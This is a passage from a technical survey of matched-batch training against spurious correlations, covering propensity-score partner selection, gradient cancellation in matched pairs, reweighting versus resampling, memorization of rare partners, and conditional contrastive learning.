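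3. For each of these labels, search the anchor's environment for the example with that label whose propensity score is closest to the anchor's.
4. Put the anchor and its a partners into the batch.

With |E| training environments, the batch contains B × |E| × (a + 1) examples. The classifier can then train on it with any method, because matching changes only how examples are selected.

The search stays within one environment because the score depends on the environment. In Colored MNIST, red indicates label 1 more reliably in the second training environment than in the first. The same colour therefore has two scores, and a search across environments could reject a good partner. Within the second environment, the partner of a red digit with label 1 should be one of the few red digits with label 0.

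Wang and colleagues mostly measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two score vectors. For a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, they use the largest difference between corresponding entries. They report that the choice of measure usually has little effect on the results.

### How many partners

If every match is exact, one can calculate how much of the correlation survives. Fix an environment and a nuisance value, and let p be the probability of some label y at that value in the original data. An anchor has label y with probability p. If it has another label, which happens with probability 1 − p, then y is among the a labels drawn from the other m − 1 with probability a/(m − 1). Each anchor therefore contributes p + (1 − p) · a/(m − 1) examples with label y on average. Dividing by the a + 1 examples that each anchor brings into the batch gives the formula of Wang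 and colleagues for the probability of y after matching:

p̂ = (1/(a + 1)) · ( a/(m − 1) + ((m − a − 1)/(m − 1)) · p )

The table below shows how the result depends on a for ten classes and a background that indicates one class with a probability of 0.9. The last column assumes that the other nine classes are equally common on this background.

| Partners per anchor (a) | Probability of the indicated class | Probability of each other class |
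|---|---|---|
| 0 (no matching) | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Balance is complete only at a = m − 1, when every anchor brings a partner from each of the other classes. With two classes, a single partner achieves this. The formula also has a simpler form. Matching reduces the distance of every label probability from 1/m by the same factor:

p̂ − 1/m = ( (m − 1 − a) / ((a + 1)(m − 1)) ) · ( p − 1/m )

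For large m and small a, the factor is close to 1/(a + 1). The first partner reduces the excess probability to about half its original value, the second reduces it to about a third, and each additional partner reduces it by less.

Real matches are inexact, and this does more harm when a is large. A cow in a pasture may have close partners among sheep and horses, but if penguins are one of the classes, the closest penguin may still stand on ice. Including it gives the batch another example of the link between penguins and ice. The average partner is no worse when a is large, because the program draws the labels at random. But partners make up a larger share of the batch, half at a = 1 and nine tenths at a = 9, while the anchors' share of correctly represented backgrounds falls. In the extreme case, every partner has the background typical of its own class, and the added examples reproduce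 the original correlation.

Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the quality of the matches and the remaining dependence. In their test on the ten-class digits, accuracy rose with a and then levelled off. They chose one to three partners for most datasets, four for the ten-class digits and five for DomainNet, which has 345 classes. Even in theory, these batches are far from balanced. On OfficeHome, which has 65 classes, they used two partners. By the formula, a background that indicates one class with a probability of 0.9 before matching would still indicate it with a probability of 0.30 afterwards, compared with 0.015 for a random guess.

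### Taking the nearest example with another label

Li and colleagues match on the nuisance representation directly and do not draw a label first. Their program runs in this order:

1. Train the extractor G, as described earlier.
2. Build a balanced validation set, as described below.
3. Draw a random batch from the training data.
4. For each example x in it, compute the nuisance representation G(x).
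5. Among the training examples with a different label, find the one whose representation is closest, and add it to the batch.
6. Update the classifier on the enlarged batch, by ordinary training or another method.
7. At regular intervals, measure the classifier's accuracy on the balanced validation set.
8. Return to the third step until training ends.

Their definition of a balanced batch also requires the partner to come from the anchor's environment. If the representation captures the nuisance well, matching this way comes close to King and Nielsen's blocked experiment, since both examples in a pair have nearly the same background.

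With two classes and exact matches, Li and colleagues' rule balances the labels as well as Wang and colleagues' method. With more classes, the results differ. Suppose 90% of the animals in pastures are cows, 9% are sheep and 1% are camels. The nearest animal that is not a cow will usually be a sheep, because sheep outnumber camels there. With exact matches, the pasture pictures in a batch built by Li and colleagues' rule would be about 50% cows, 45% sheep and 5% camels. A pasture would then be only slightly stronger evidence for a cow than for a sheep, but it would still be strong evidence against a camel. Drawing the label first, with one partner per anchor, would give about 47% cows, 27% sheep and 25% camels.

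Li and colleagues also want the batch to keep the class proportions of the training set, so they admit each partner with a probability that depends on those proportions. However, they give no formula for this probability, and their pseudocode adds every partner. The difference matters when the classes are unequal. Suppose 60% of the animals are cows, with nine cows to every camel on grass and nine camels to every cow on sand. Adding every partner produces equal numbers of cows and camels on both backgrounds, so the background no longer helps predict the animal, but the share of cows falls to 50%.

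To bring the share of cows back to 60%, one could admit every cow partner but only four in nine camel partners. Cows would then make up 67% of the animals on grass and 51% of those on sand. These shares are much closer than the original 90% and 10%, but the ground still helps to predict the animal. With two classes, any admission probability below 1 that depends only on the partner's class leaves some correlation between class and background. It seems better to admit all partners and give each class a fixed weight in the loss, which restores the class proportions and keeps the background uninformative.

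### Choosing a model on balanced validation data

Training usually produces many candidate classifiers, from different settings and different points in the same run. Researchers typically choose among them by their accuracy on validation data, which are examples set aside from the training environments. Li and colleagues point out that these examples contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, so choosing this way favours classifiers that rely on it. DomainBed, a widely used benchmark suite for generalization to new environments, recommends that researchers disclose any use of test data to choose a classifier.

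On held-out data from the two training environments of Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses colour is ten percentage points more accurate than one that uses shape, so the usual procedure would choose the colour classifier, which fails at test. On balanced data, the shape classifier leads by 25 points and would be chosen instead. Balanced training alone might therefore fail to help if one of the candidates still used colour and scored higher for it on the validation data.

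Li and colleagues balance the validation data in the same way as the batches. For each validation example, they compute the nuisance representation, find the closest validation example with a different label, and put both into a new set, which contains no test data. In their experiments, balancing the validation data improved accuracy in the hardest environment even when the training batches remained random.

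Wang and colleagues considered the same procedure but decided against it because they doubted that a typical validation set is large enough to supply good matches. If a validation set had 450 cows on grass, 450 camels on sand and 50 of each animal on the other ground, each camel on grass would appear about ten times in the balanced set, once as an anchor and nine times as a partner. Repeating a picture adds no information. For a classifier that is right 75% of the time in every group, the standard error of the measured accuracy would rise from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. That could change the choice between two similar classifiers, but it is small next to the 25-point gap between colour and shape. Poor matches are a more serious worry because they would leave part of the correlation in the validation set. The validation set also depends on the same extractor as the training batches, so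 if the extractor misses part of the nuisance, both will be unbalanced in the same way and the problem will not show up in the measured accuracy.

Wang and colleagues instead recommend ordinary validation data from the training environments, and they chose the number of partners, a, this way too. By Li and colleagues' argument, this probably favours small values of a, because a classifier that still uses the nuisance a little does better on that data. Wang and colleagues' values may therefore be lower than the best ones for a new environment.

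### The cost of the search

A simple program finds the closest partner by comparing the anchor with every candidate. Over the whole dataset, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of examples, which Wang and colleagues name as a possible bottleneck. Comparing every image with every other takes about 100 million comparisons for the 9,991 images of PACS and about 344 billion for the 586,575 images of DomainNet. Searching only within one environment or class reduces the number of comparisons, but it still grows with the square of the number of examples.

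The encoder or extractor stays fixed while the classifier trains, so a program can find and store all the partners beforehand, as Wang and colleagues suggest. Their method draws the labels again each time, so it needs the closest example with every other label for each training example. For DomainNet, that is about 200 million partners, which fit in an ordinary computer's memory.

A fixed list pairs an anchor with the same few partners throughout training. Schwab and colleagues worried that the network might then overfit to a few examples with unusual scores, so they picked each partner at random from the six closest. The precaution was unnecessary in their tests, where pools of 1 to 15 candidates gave no significant differences.

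They also found a much faster way to search when the score is a single number. For each treatment, they sort the examples by score once, then find the closest value by binary search, which halves the remaining list at every step and takes about 18 steps for 262,144 examples. This works with more than two treatments because they compare only one entry of the score vector, the probability of the treatment they are looking for. Among examples with the same probability of treatment i, the covariates have the same distribution whether or not the examples received i. Matching on one entry at a time is therefore enough to balance the batch if every anchor gets a partner for each treatment it did not receive. The same shortcut should work for labels with a = m − 1, but Wang and colleagues compare whole vectors, and Li and colleagues' representations have no single order to sort by.

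Training also takes more computation, because the network must process each anchor's partners as well as the anchor. With 32 anchors from each of five training environments and five partners per anchor, as on DomainNet, a batch would contain 960 images instead of 160. Li and colleagues add only one partner per anchor, but they still had to use smaller batches for large images to avoid running out of GPU memory.

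## What matching does to the gradient

Matching changes training because the two examples in a pair pull on the nuisance in opposite directions. This is easiest to see in *logistic regression*, a classifier with one weight per feature. Suppose two numbers describe each photograph: a stable feature c, which measures how cow-like the animal's shape is, and a nuisance z, which measures how green the ground is. The classifier computes the score uc + wz and converts it into the probability of label 1 (a cow):

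p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(uc + wz)))

The loss is −log p for a cow and −log(1 − p) for a camel. In both cases its derivative with respect to the score is p − y, so the gradient from one example is (p − y)c for u and (p − y)z for w. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights.

### One matched pair

Take a cow with stable feature c₁ and a camel with stable feature c₀, both on ground with the same z. The sum of their gradients is

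on w: (p₁ − 1)z + p₀z = (p₁ + p₀ − 1)z

on u: (p₁ − 1)c₁ + p₀c₀

At the start both weights are zero, so both probabilities are 0.5. The gradient on w is then zero, and the gradient on u is −(c₁ − c₀)/2. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so the first step changes only u, the weight on the animal's shape, and raises it if the cow has the larger c.

A matched pair also corrects a model that already relies on the ground. With z = 1, w = 2 and u = 0, the model gives both animals a 0.88 probability of being a cow, and the gradient on w is 0.88 + 0.88 − 1 = 0.76. One step at a learning rate of 0.1 reduces w from 2 to about 1.92. While u is zero, the gradient on w equals z·tanh(wz/2), which has the same sign as w, so matched pairs push w towards zero whether it is positive or negative.

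In an unmatched pair, the nuisance values differ by some amount d = z₁ − z₀, and the initial gradient on w is −d/2. If grass has z = 1 and sand has z = −1, a cow on grass and a camel on sand give a gradient of −1. If the stable feature is also 1 for cows and −1 for camels, this is exactly as large as the gradient on u, and the model starts to rely on the ground as fast as on the animal. (An imperfect match leaves a smaller d, to which the same formula applies.)

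In a random batch where 90% of the animals stand on their usual ground, the gradient on w averages −0.4 per example at the start of training. If the ground were the only feature, training would increase w until the predicted probability reached 90%, at w = ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) call this initial push *statistical skew* in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. If the nuisance takes the values B and −B and agrees with the label at a rate q, the first step moves the nuisance's weight in proportion to (2q − 1)B. Later steps undo this very slowly because gradients shrink as the loss falls. In their linear model, the nuisance's contribution relative to that of the stable feature declines only as 1/ln t over training time t, even if its limit is zero. In a perfectly matched batch, q = 0.5 and the first push disappears.

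A single matched pair can still move w away from zero later in training. If c is 1 for cows and 0 for camels and u has reached 2, the predicted probabilities at w = 0 are 0.88 for the cow and 0.5 for the camel, and the gradient on w is 0.38z. But a pair on sand has the opposite z, so its gradient cancels that of a pair on grass. If one kind of ground is more common, an intercept (a constant added to every score) can remove the remainder.

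More generally, w = 0 minimizes the average loss whenever z is independent of the label and the stable feature taken together. The logistic loss is convex in the score, so replacing wz with its average can't raise the average loss, and the intercept can supply that average. Independence from the label alone isn't enough, because the ground might still help predict the label once the animal's shape is known.

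### What carries over to deep networks

A deep network learns its own features, but its last layer is usually a logistic regression on them, with a score of Σ vₖhₖ(x). Here hₖ(x) is the output of the k-th unit in the layer below and vₖ is its weight. For a matched pair, the gradient on vₖ is

(p₁ − 1)hₖ(x₁) + p₀hₖ(x₀)

If a unit responds only to green ground, its output is the same for both photographs and the earlier result applies. If it responds to cow shapes on green ground, its output differs within the pair, and its weight grows even though it partly detects the nuisance.

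In the lower layers, a pair's gradients cancel exactly only if, at each layer, the two photographs produce the same inputs and opposite error signals. This is because the gradient on a weight is the product of the input to that weight and an error signal that *backpropagation* passes down from the output. Suppose a green pixel has the same value in both photographs but feeds a unit that is active for the cow and inactive for the camel. If the unit is a ReLU, which outputs zero when inactive, the camel's error signal is zero and nothing offsets the cow's contribution to the gradient on the pixel's weight. A pair on sand also updates the same unit's weights on sandy pixels, so the unit need not come to favour either ground, but this balance depends on many pairs rather than holding within each one.

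Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. A small leftover gradient that always has the same sign can therefore still move a weight at nearly full speed.

The linear derivation may nevertheless describe the most important part of the effect. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained networks on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and with group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. When they replaced each network's last layer with one fitted to a small set with equal groups, the figures became 91.1% and 90.0%. The ordinary network had therefore learned the birds' features about as well as the group DRO network, but its last layer had weighted them badly. The results for reweighted training were similar. Nobody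 seems to have run this test on matched batches, but matching probably also works largely through the last layer.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining the last layer on new examples improved worst-group accuracy only if those examples were better balanced than the original training set.

### Matching compared with importance weights

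The importance weight p(y)/p(y | z), which Puli and colleagues give each example, cancels the factor p(y | z) in the training distribution and leaves the nuisance-randomized distribution:

p(x | y, z) · p(y) · p(z)

Matched batches also follow this distribution if there are two equally common labels, the matches are exact, and the program picks each partner at random from the candidates. The two methods then have the same expected gradient, but differ in how much the gradient of a single batch varies around it.

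The table compares the gradient on w at the start of training, with z equal to 1 or −1 and nine in ten animals on their usual ground. The last column gives the standard deviation of the average over a batch of 64 examples.

| Method | Expected gradient on w | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.40 | 0.04 |
| Importance weights | 0 | 0.10 |
| Drawing the four groups equally often | 0 | 0.06 |
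| Exactly matched pairs | 0 | 0 |

Weighting is the noisiest method because a batch contains only about six animals on unusual ground, each with a weight of 5, so one more or one fewer makes a large difference. Sampling the groups at equal rates removes the large weights, but the mix of groups in each batch still varies by chance. In a matched batch, the gradients cancel within every pair.

In *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, An, Ying and Zhu (2020) derive how reweighting and resampling differ. If a group makes up a share f of the data but should make up a share a, its contribution to the second moment of the gradient is proportional to a²/f under reweighting and to a under resampling. For a group that makes up a tenth of the data but should make up half, these factors are 2.5 and 0.5.

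Besides slowing training, the extra noise can change the solution it reaches. An and colleagues built a one-parameter problem with a better minimum at θ = 1 and a worse one at θ = −1. The better minimum depends on a group that makes up only 10% of the data but should make up 60%. By their conditions, weighted training stays near the better minimum only if the learning rate is at most 1/3, compared with 2 for resampling. In a simulation at a rate of 0.5, weighted training moved to the worse minimum within a few steps, while resampling stayed at the better one.

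The noise difference also appears in large models. Li, Xu and colleagues (*Upsample or Upweight?*, 2024) trained a translation model on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. The variance of the gradient's size between batches was 2.25 when they gave Romanian more weight in the loss and 0.62 when they drew it more often. Drawing Romanian more often made the model learn faster, but with enough training both methods reached the same validation loss. In a similar experiment with French in place of Czech, strong oversampling caused the model to overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French.

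Rare combinations of label and nuisance cause different problems for weighting and matching. Weighting requires an estimate of p(y | z), and where the true value is 0.01, an estimate of 0.005 doubles the weight. Matching on the nuisance representation doesn't require this estimate, but where a combination is rare, the closest partner may be a poor match.

### Why weights fade once the model fits every example

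Large networks can usually classify all of their training examples correctly, and importance weights then gradually lose their influence. The *margin* m of an example is its score, signed so that a positive value means a correct prediction. For a well-classified example, the gradient's size is roughly its weight times e^(−m), so a weight of 9 has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln 9, or about 2.2. This matters when margins are around 3. But once the model separates the classes, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up its scores, so margins keep growing. When they are around 100, a difference of 2.2 hardly moves the boundary between the classes.

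In a linear model, the boundary approaches that of the *max-margin classifier*, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. This definition does not include the importance weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) works out the theory, and *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to methods that keep changing the importance weights during training.

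Experiments agree with the theory. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports tests with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256 on several kinds of networks and data. The weights had a large effect early in training, but for most ratios the results eventually became indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. L2 regularization, which penalizes large network weights, restored some of the effect, presumably because it keeps margins from growing indefinitely. Dropout, another form of regularization, did not. Zhai and colleagues show that regularization too weak to affect training accuracy also fails to restore the effect.

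The result requires a model that fits everything. Retraining only the last layer often leaves some examples misclassified, and Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) show in *Thumb on the Scale* that weights still work in that case but have to be larger than usual. In their model with two normally distributed classes and a squared loss, let π be the share of the rarer class and δ the number of parameters per example. The weight that equalizes the two error rates is

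(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) · δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the usual weight. For a class that makes up 20% of the data, with one parameter for every five examples, the formula gives a weight of 7 instead of the usual 4. If δ is 2π or more, no weight can equalize the error rates.

The effect of matching can fade in the same way. Drawing an example nine times as often has the same average effect as giving it a weight of 9, and neither adds a new example. Every training example also serves as an anchor, so matching uses the same distinct examples as ordinary training. A linear model that separates them should therefore approach the same max-margin boundary with or without matching, if training continues indefinitely.

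Real training stops long before the last layer reaches the max-margin solution. Hill and colleagues found that the last layers of networks were still clearly different from it after ten times the usual number of steps. The benefit of balanced early steps may therefore last in practice, but the theory doesn't predict for how long.

### Biases that balancing leaves in place

The max-margin boundary ignores the nuisance, and so does no harm, when the only inputs are one perfect stable feature and one nuisance. Nagarajan and colleagues explain why richer data are different. They observed on digits and small photographs that fitting more examples through their stable features takes larger weights. A model can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the ground for the majority and the animal's shape only for the minority that the ground would misclassify. They call this second mechanism *geometric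 skew*.

Let N be the size (norm) of the weights needed to fit all the examples by their stable features alone, and M the size needed for the minority only. If the nuisance is 1 or −1, its weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√(M/N) ≤ w ≤ N/M − 1

If M is a sixteenth of N, w is at least 0.5. Changing the ground then changes the score by at least 1, which is enough to cancel the minimum margin. If M equals N, the upper bound on w is zero, so the classifier does not use the ground.

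Duplicating examples changes neither M nor N, so matching by duplication removes the statistical skew but leaves the geometric skew. Discarding majority examples reduces both skews. This may explain why, in networks with more parameters than examples, discarding majority examples reduced errors on the minority but giving the minority larger weights did not. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a paper on a software library for training robust models, summarizes this result from 2020.

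Geometric skew can occur even when a model has fewer parameters than training examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs. One input was the label itself, a perfect stable feature. Another was a nuisance that was ten times as large and agreed with the label 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise. The model fit all the training examples, but its accuracy fell below 40% when they reversed the correlation between nuisance and label. On new examples where the two disagreed, it was right about 30% of the time.

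The model had fitted the training examples of that kind through their noise. An example's noise vector has a squared length of about 298, but its inner product with another example's noise vector is typically only about ±17. Weights built from the exceptions' noise therefore raise the exceptions' own margins far more than they change other examples' margins. The nuisance is ten times as large as the stable feature, so using it takes only a tenth of the weight. Combining the nuisance with noise needs smaller weights overall than using the stable feature.

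As a remedy, Puli and colleagues propose a loss that falls as the margin grows to a threshold and rises beyond it, which pushes all the margins towards the same value. In their linear problem, with fewer inputs than examples, a model can give every example the same margin only by using the stable feature alone. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) instead proposes a loss that encourages larger margins for minority groups. Unlike weighting or repeating examples, both losses change the solution that training moves towards, and one could combine either with matched batches.

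It is uncertain how far the max-margin theory explains real networks, partly because convergence is slow. Hill and colleagues also found only weak to moderate correlations between a group's smallest margin and its test accuracy. On a benchmark of toxic online comments, the correlations were close to zero.

### Memorizing a rare partner

Balanced batches also make rare examples easier to memorize, because the same few serve repeatedly as partners. Waterbirds has 3,498 training images of landbirds on land but only 56 of waterbirds on land. If a program matched exactly by background and used all the candidates equally, each of those 56 images would appear about 63 times in one pass through the anchors, while each image of a landbird on land would appear about once. A nearest-neighbour search would probably use some of the 56 even more often and others hardly at all.

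Memorization can eliminate the correction derived at the beginning. In the matched pair with z = 1, w = 2 and u = 0, the network might learn to recognize the camel by a crooked fence in its picture, lowering the camel's score by 4 to −2. The camel's predicted probability of being a cow would then be 0.12, while the cow's would still be 0.88. The gradient on w would be 0.88 + 0.12 − 1 = 0, so the pair would no longer reduce the model's reliance on grass. A new camel on grass, without the fence, would still get a probability of 0.88 of being a cow.

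The model also learns the stable feature more slowly. If c is 1 for the cow and −1 for the camel, the gradient on u is −0.24, compared with −1 at the start of training. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes the same mechanism in ordinary training, where memorization reduces the training loss to zero and learning stops before the model has picked up the more meaningful patterns.

The best evidence that repetition does damage comes from methods related to matching. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced the classes by either drawing the rarer class more often in each batch or giving it a larger weight. On CelebA and on the toxic comments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training runs and ended up no better than without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting on the minority group within the rarer class, such as the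 blond men in CelebA. They balanced only the classes, but Hill and colleagues later found a similar collapse on both datasets after explicitly balancing the combinations of class and nuisance. Izmailov and colleagues also saw reweighted training deteriorate over time on several datasets and had to stop it early.

None of these experiments shows directly that the networks memorized the rare examples. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) attempted a more direct test on Waterbirds, using a network trained in the ordinary way until it fit the data. He blurred every training image and checked whether the prediction changed. It changed for about 70% of the birds on unusual backgrounds, but only for 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar concludes that the network had memorized the unusual images. However, the blur removes the details of the bird and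 leaves the colours of the background, so a network that combined real features of the bird with the background would also change its prediction on the same images. The result is therefore only weak evidence of memorization, and it comes from a single training run.

LaBonte and colleagues limited the repetition by first discarding part of the larger class and then drawing the smaller class more often to make up the remaining difference. This worked better than either step alone on Waterbirds and the toxic comments, but on CelebA discarding alone worked best. A matching program could do something similar by using fewer majority examples as anchors. With 560 landbirds on land instead of 3,498, each waterbird on land would appear about 11 times per pass instead of 63, but the other 2,938 images would go unused. Early stopping also seems to prevent most of the collapse, but choosing when to stop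 requires balanced validation data.

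## Matching in contrastive and self-supervised training

An ordinary classifier computes its loss one example at a time, so a matched partner can only offset the anchor's gradient. In *contrastive learning*, the loss compares examples within a batch, so matching changes which examples are compared. A network turns each input into a vector. For each anchor, the loss pulls the vector of one other input, the *positive*, towards the anchor's vector and pushes the vectors of several others, the *negatives*, away. Self-supervised training does this without labels. The positive is usually another crop or a distorted copy of the anchor's image, and the negatives are other images. Researchers then typically freeze the network and train a simple classifier on its vectors.

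### Why a shared nuisance cancels

The most common contrastive loss is InfoNCE. For an anchor x, a positive y₀ and negatives y₁ to yₙ, it is

−log( e^f(x, y₀) / Σⱼ e^f(x, yⱼ) )

where the sum runs over the positive and all the negatives, and f is the cosine similarity of two vectors divided by a constant. The loss is low if the network can pick the positive out of the n + 1 candidates.

Suppose the anchor is a crop of a cow on grass. The positive comes from the same photograph, so it shows grass too. If four of seven random negatives show sand, a network that encodes only the ground can rule out those four. Its loss falls from ln 8 (about 2.08) to ln 4 (about 1.39), although it has learned nothing about animals.

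Now let all seven negatives show the same kind of grass, and suppose the score is a sum f = a + b, where a compares the animals and b the grounds. Every candidate then has the same b, so

e^(a₀ + b) / Σⱼ e^(aⱼ + b) = e^a₀ / Σⱼ e^aⱼ

The ground's contribution to the loss cancels, so its gradient is zero throughout training, whereas a matched pair in an ordinary classifier makes it zero only at the start. But a feature that responds to cow shapes on grass doesn't cancel.

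### Conditional contrastive learning

Tsai, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Contrastive Learning*, turn this into a general method. They choose a variable z whose influence they want to remove, such as speaker identity. At each training step they pick one speaker and draw both positives and negatives only from that speaker's recordings.

They justify the method with *mutual information*, which measures how much one view of an example reveals about another. Lowering the InfoNCE loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information I(X; Y) between the two views. The conditional loss does the same for

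I(X; Y | Z) = E[ KL( p(x, y | z) ‖ p(x | z) · p(y | z) ) ]

which is what one view still reveals about the other once we know z. If z is plainly visible in both views, the two quantities differ by exactly the entropy of z. For two equally common backgrounds that is one bit, which a network can gain by encoding the background in ordinary training but not in conditional training. Tsai and colleagues' full version also feeds z into the scoring function. A cheaper version leaves it out and bounds a smaller quantity.

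They tested both on 100 hours of English speech from 251 speakers. Conditioning on the speaker raised accuracy at recognizing speech sounds from 63.6% to 64.3% and lowered accuracy at recognizing the speaker from 93.4% to 71.2%. Guessing would identify the speaker about 0.4% of the time, so most of the information about the speaker remained. The loss doesn't reward the network for encoding the speaker or penalize it for doing so. The loss is also computed on the output of a small additional network, while the later classifier uses that network's input.

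The benefit was clearer when Tsai and colleagues trained one network on three image collections at once and conditioned on the collection. Mixing the collections without conditioning lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, from 53.4% to 50.4%, while mixing them with conditioning raised it to 57.5%. Presumably the unconditioned network used some of its capacity to tell the collections apart. On census data, conditioning on gender cut the difference between the classifier's average outputs for men and women from 0.23 to 0.06, but all the methods in that comparison also explicitly limited how much the vectors could reveal about gender.

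Without labels, a negative on the same background can easily belong to the anchor's class. If nine in ten animals on grass are cows, about nine in ten of a cow's negatives are other cows, and the loss pushes them apart. Most comparisons then teach the network to distinguish individual cows rather than cows from camels. Wu, Mosse and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, warn of a similar problem when negatives resemble the anchor overall. The network may learn to tell two cats apart by their fur but fail to tell animals from cars. They therefore skip the most similar candidates, draw negatives from a band just below them, and gradually narrow it during training. This raised accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points across several contrastive methods.

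### Weights in place of exact matches

Conditioning requires several examples with the same value of the nuisance z, which are rare when z is continuous. *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel* (Tsai, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead uses every example in the batch and weights each one by how similar its z is to the anchor's. To condition on an age of 80, for instance, it gives the most weight to people between about 70 and 90.

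For a batch of b examples, let K be the b × b matrix of similarities between their values of z, I the identity matrix, and λ a positive constant. The method estimates the average of e^f over negatives that share the value zᵢ of anchor i as

Σⱼ w(zⱼ, zᵢ) · e^f(xᵢ, yⱼ), where w(zⱼ, zᵢ) = [ (K + λI)⁻¹ K ]ⱼᵢ

It multiplies this estimate by b − 1 and uses the result in place of the sum over the negatives.

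In one extreme case, z takes only a few values, with a similarity of 1 between equal values and 0 between different ones. Each of the m examples with the anchor's value then gets a weight of 1/(m + λ) and the rest get none, which is close to ordinary conditioning. In the other, every example has a unique z with no similarity to any other, so all the weight falls on the anchor's own positive. The same term then appears in the numerator and the denominator, f cancels completely, and the network learns nothing. The similarity measure therefore has to be broad enough to give each example some neighbours.

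Tsai and colleagues tested the kernel version on handwritten digits with random background colours. Digit accuracy was 84.1% with ordinary contrastive learning, 85.9% when they sorted the colours into ten clusters and conditioned on the cluster, and 86.4% with the kernel. The error in predicting the colour from the vectors, where higher is better, was 48.8, 64.9 and 64.7 respectively. The kernel did about as well as clustering, and its main advantage here is that it doesn't require choosing the number of clusters. Because the colours had no relation to the digits, this experiment measures how much colour information remains but provides little evidence of robustness to a spurious correlation.

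The kernel made a larger difference when used for the opposite purpose, to make the network encode z. The network learns to do this when the positives share z and the negatives are random. In a collection of bird photographs with 312 yes-or-no attributes, each combination of attributes had an average of 1.001 images, so almost no images matched exactly. Accuracy in recognizing the species rose from 14.1% to 20.6% with clusters and 29.9% with the kernel. Whether the representation encodes a variable can therefore depend on whether the positives or the negatives share it.

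### Each training pair as its own class

Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, carry Wang and colleagues' balancing scores over to training without labels. They treat every pair of views as a separate class, with the anchor as its label, and every batch as a separate classification task. Their model of the data is

x⁺ = F(s, anchor) + ε

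where x⁺ is the other view, s is an unobserved nuisance and ε is noise. As in Wang and colleagues' method, a variational autoencoder learns s, with the anchor in place of the class and the batch in place of the environment. An extra term in the loss keeps the columns of one parameter matrix orthogonal, which is meant to satisfy one of the conditions for identifiability.

The propensity score of a pair is the vector of probabilities p(anchorⱼ | s) over all the pairs in the training set. To build a batch, the program proceeds as follows:

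1. Draw one pair at random and compute its score.
2. Find the remaining pair with the closest score and add it to the batch.
3. Repeat the second step until the batch has a added pairs.

Drawing a label first is unnecessary because every other pair has a different label. However, the full set of scores for 1.2 million images would contain about 1.4 trillion probabilities.

Their theorem states that if all the scores in a batch are equal, the anchor and the nuisance are independent within it. This follows from the definition of a balancing score, but the published proof uses a different argument, which doesn't establish it. The proof assumes that the algorithm draws labels at random, which it does not. It also concludes that the label has the same distribution given the nuisance as in the original data, which would leave any correlation between the two intact.

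More seriously, s may not be the nuisance at all. Qiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that it is, and that they identify s only under their assumption about its distribution given the anchor (the exponential family that Wang and colleagues also use). Wang and colleagues' decoder receives only a class label, but Qiang and colleagues' decoder receives the anchor, which is another view of the same photograph and usually shows the ground already. The code s therefore mainly has to describe how the two views differ, such as in crop and colour distortion, and matching on those differences would not balance the backgrounds.

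The method nevertheless improved every system tested on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on the learned vectors after 1,000 passes through the data.

| System | Random batches | Matched batches |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 70.45% | 73.66% |
| MoCo | 71.16% | 74.06% |
| SimSiam | 71.37% | 73.67% |
| Barlow Twins | 73.29% | 75.89% |
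| SwAV | 75.32% | 77.42% |
| DINO | 73.94% | 75.99% |
| VICRegL | 75.07% | 77.77% |

Qiang and colleagues also started SimCLR from the autoencoder's parameters. This gave 68.7%, slightly worse than starting from scratch, so the autoencoder itself was probably not responsible for the gain.

These gains are weak evidence that the method removes spurious correlations, because ImageNet's test images resemble its training images. Images in a matched batch are also more similar to each other, which makes them harder negatives, and harder negatives improve accuracy by themselves. Tsai and colleagues used the kernel method to choose negatives close to the anchor in the network's own representation, and raised accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet from 77.8% to 81.2%. Harder negatives can't explain all of the gains, since SimSiam uses no negatives. The cancellation derived above can't explain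 all of them either, because matching also raised the accuracy of MAE from 84.9% to 86.4%. MAE reconstructs hidden patches of each image separately, so its loss for one image does not depend on the rest of the batch.

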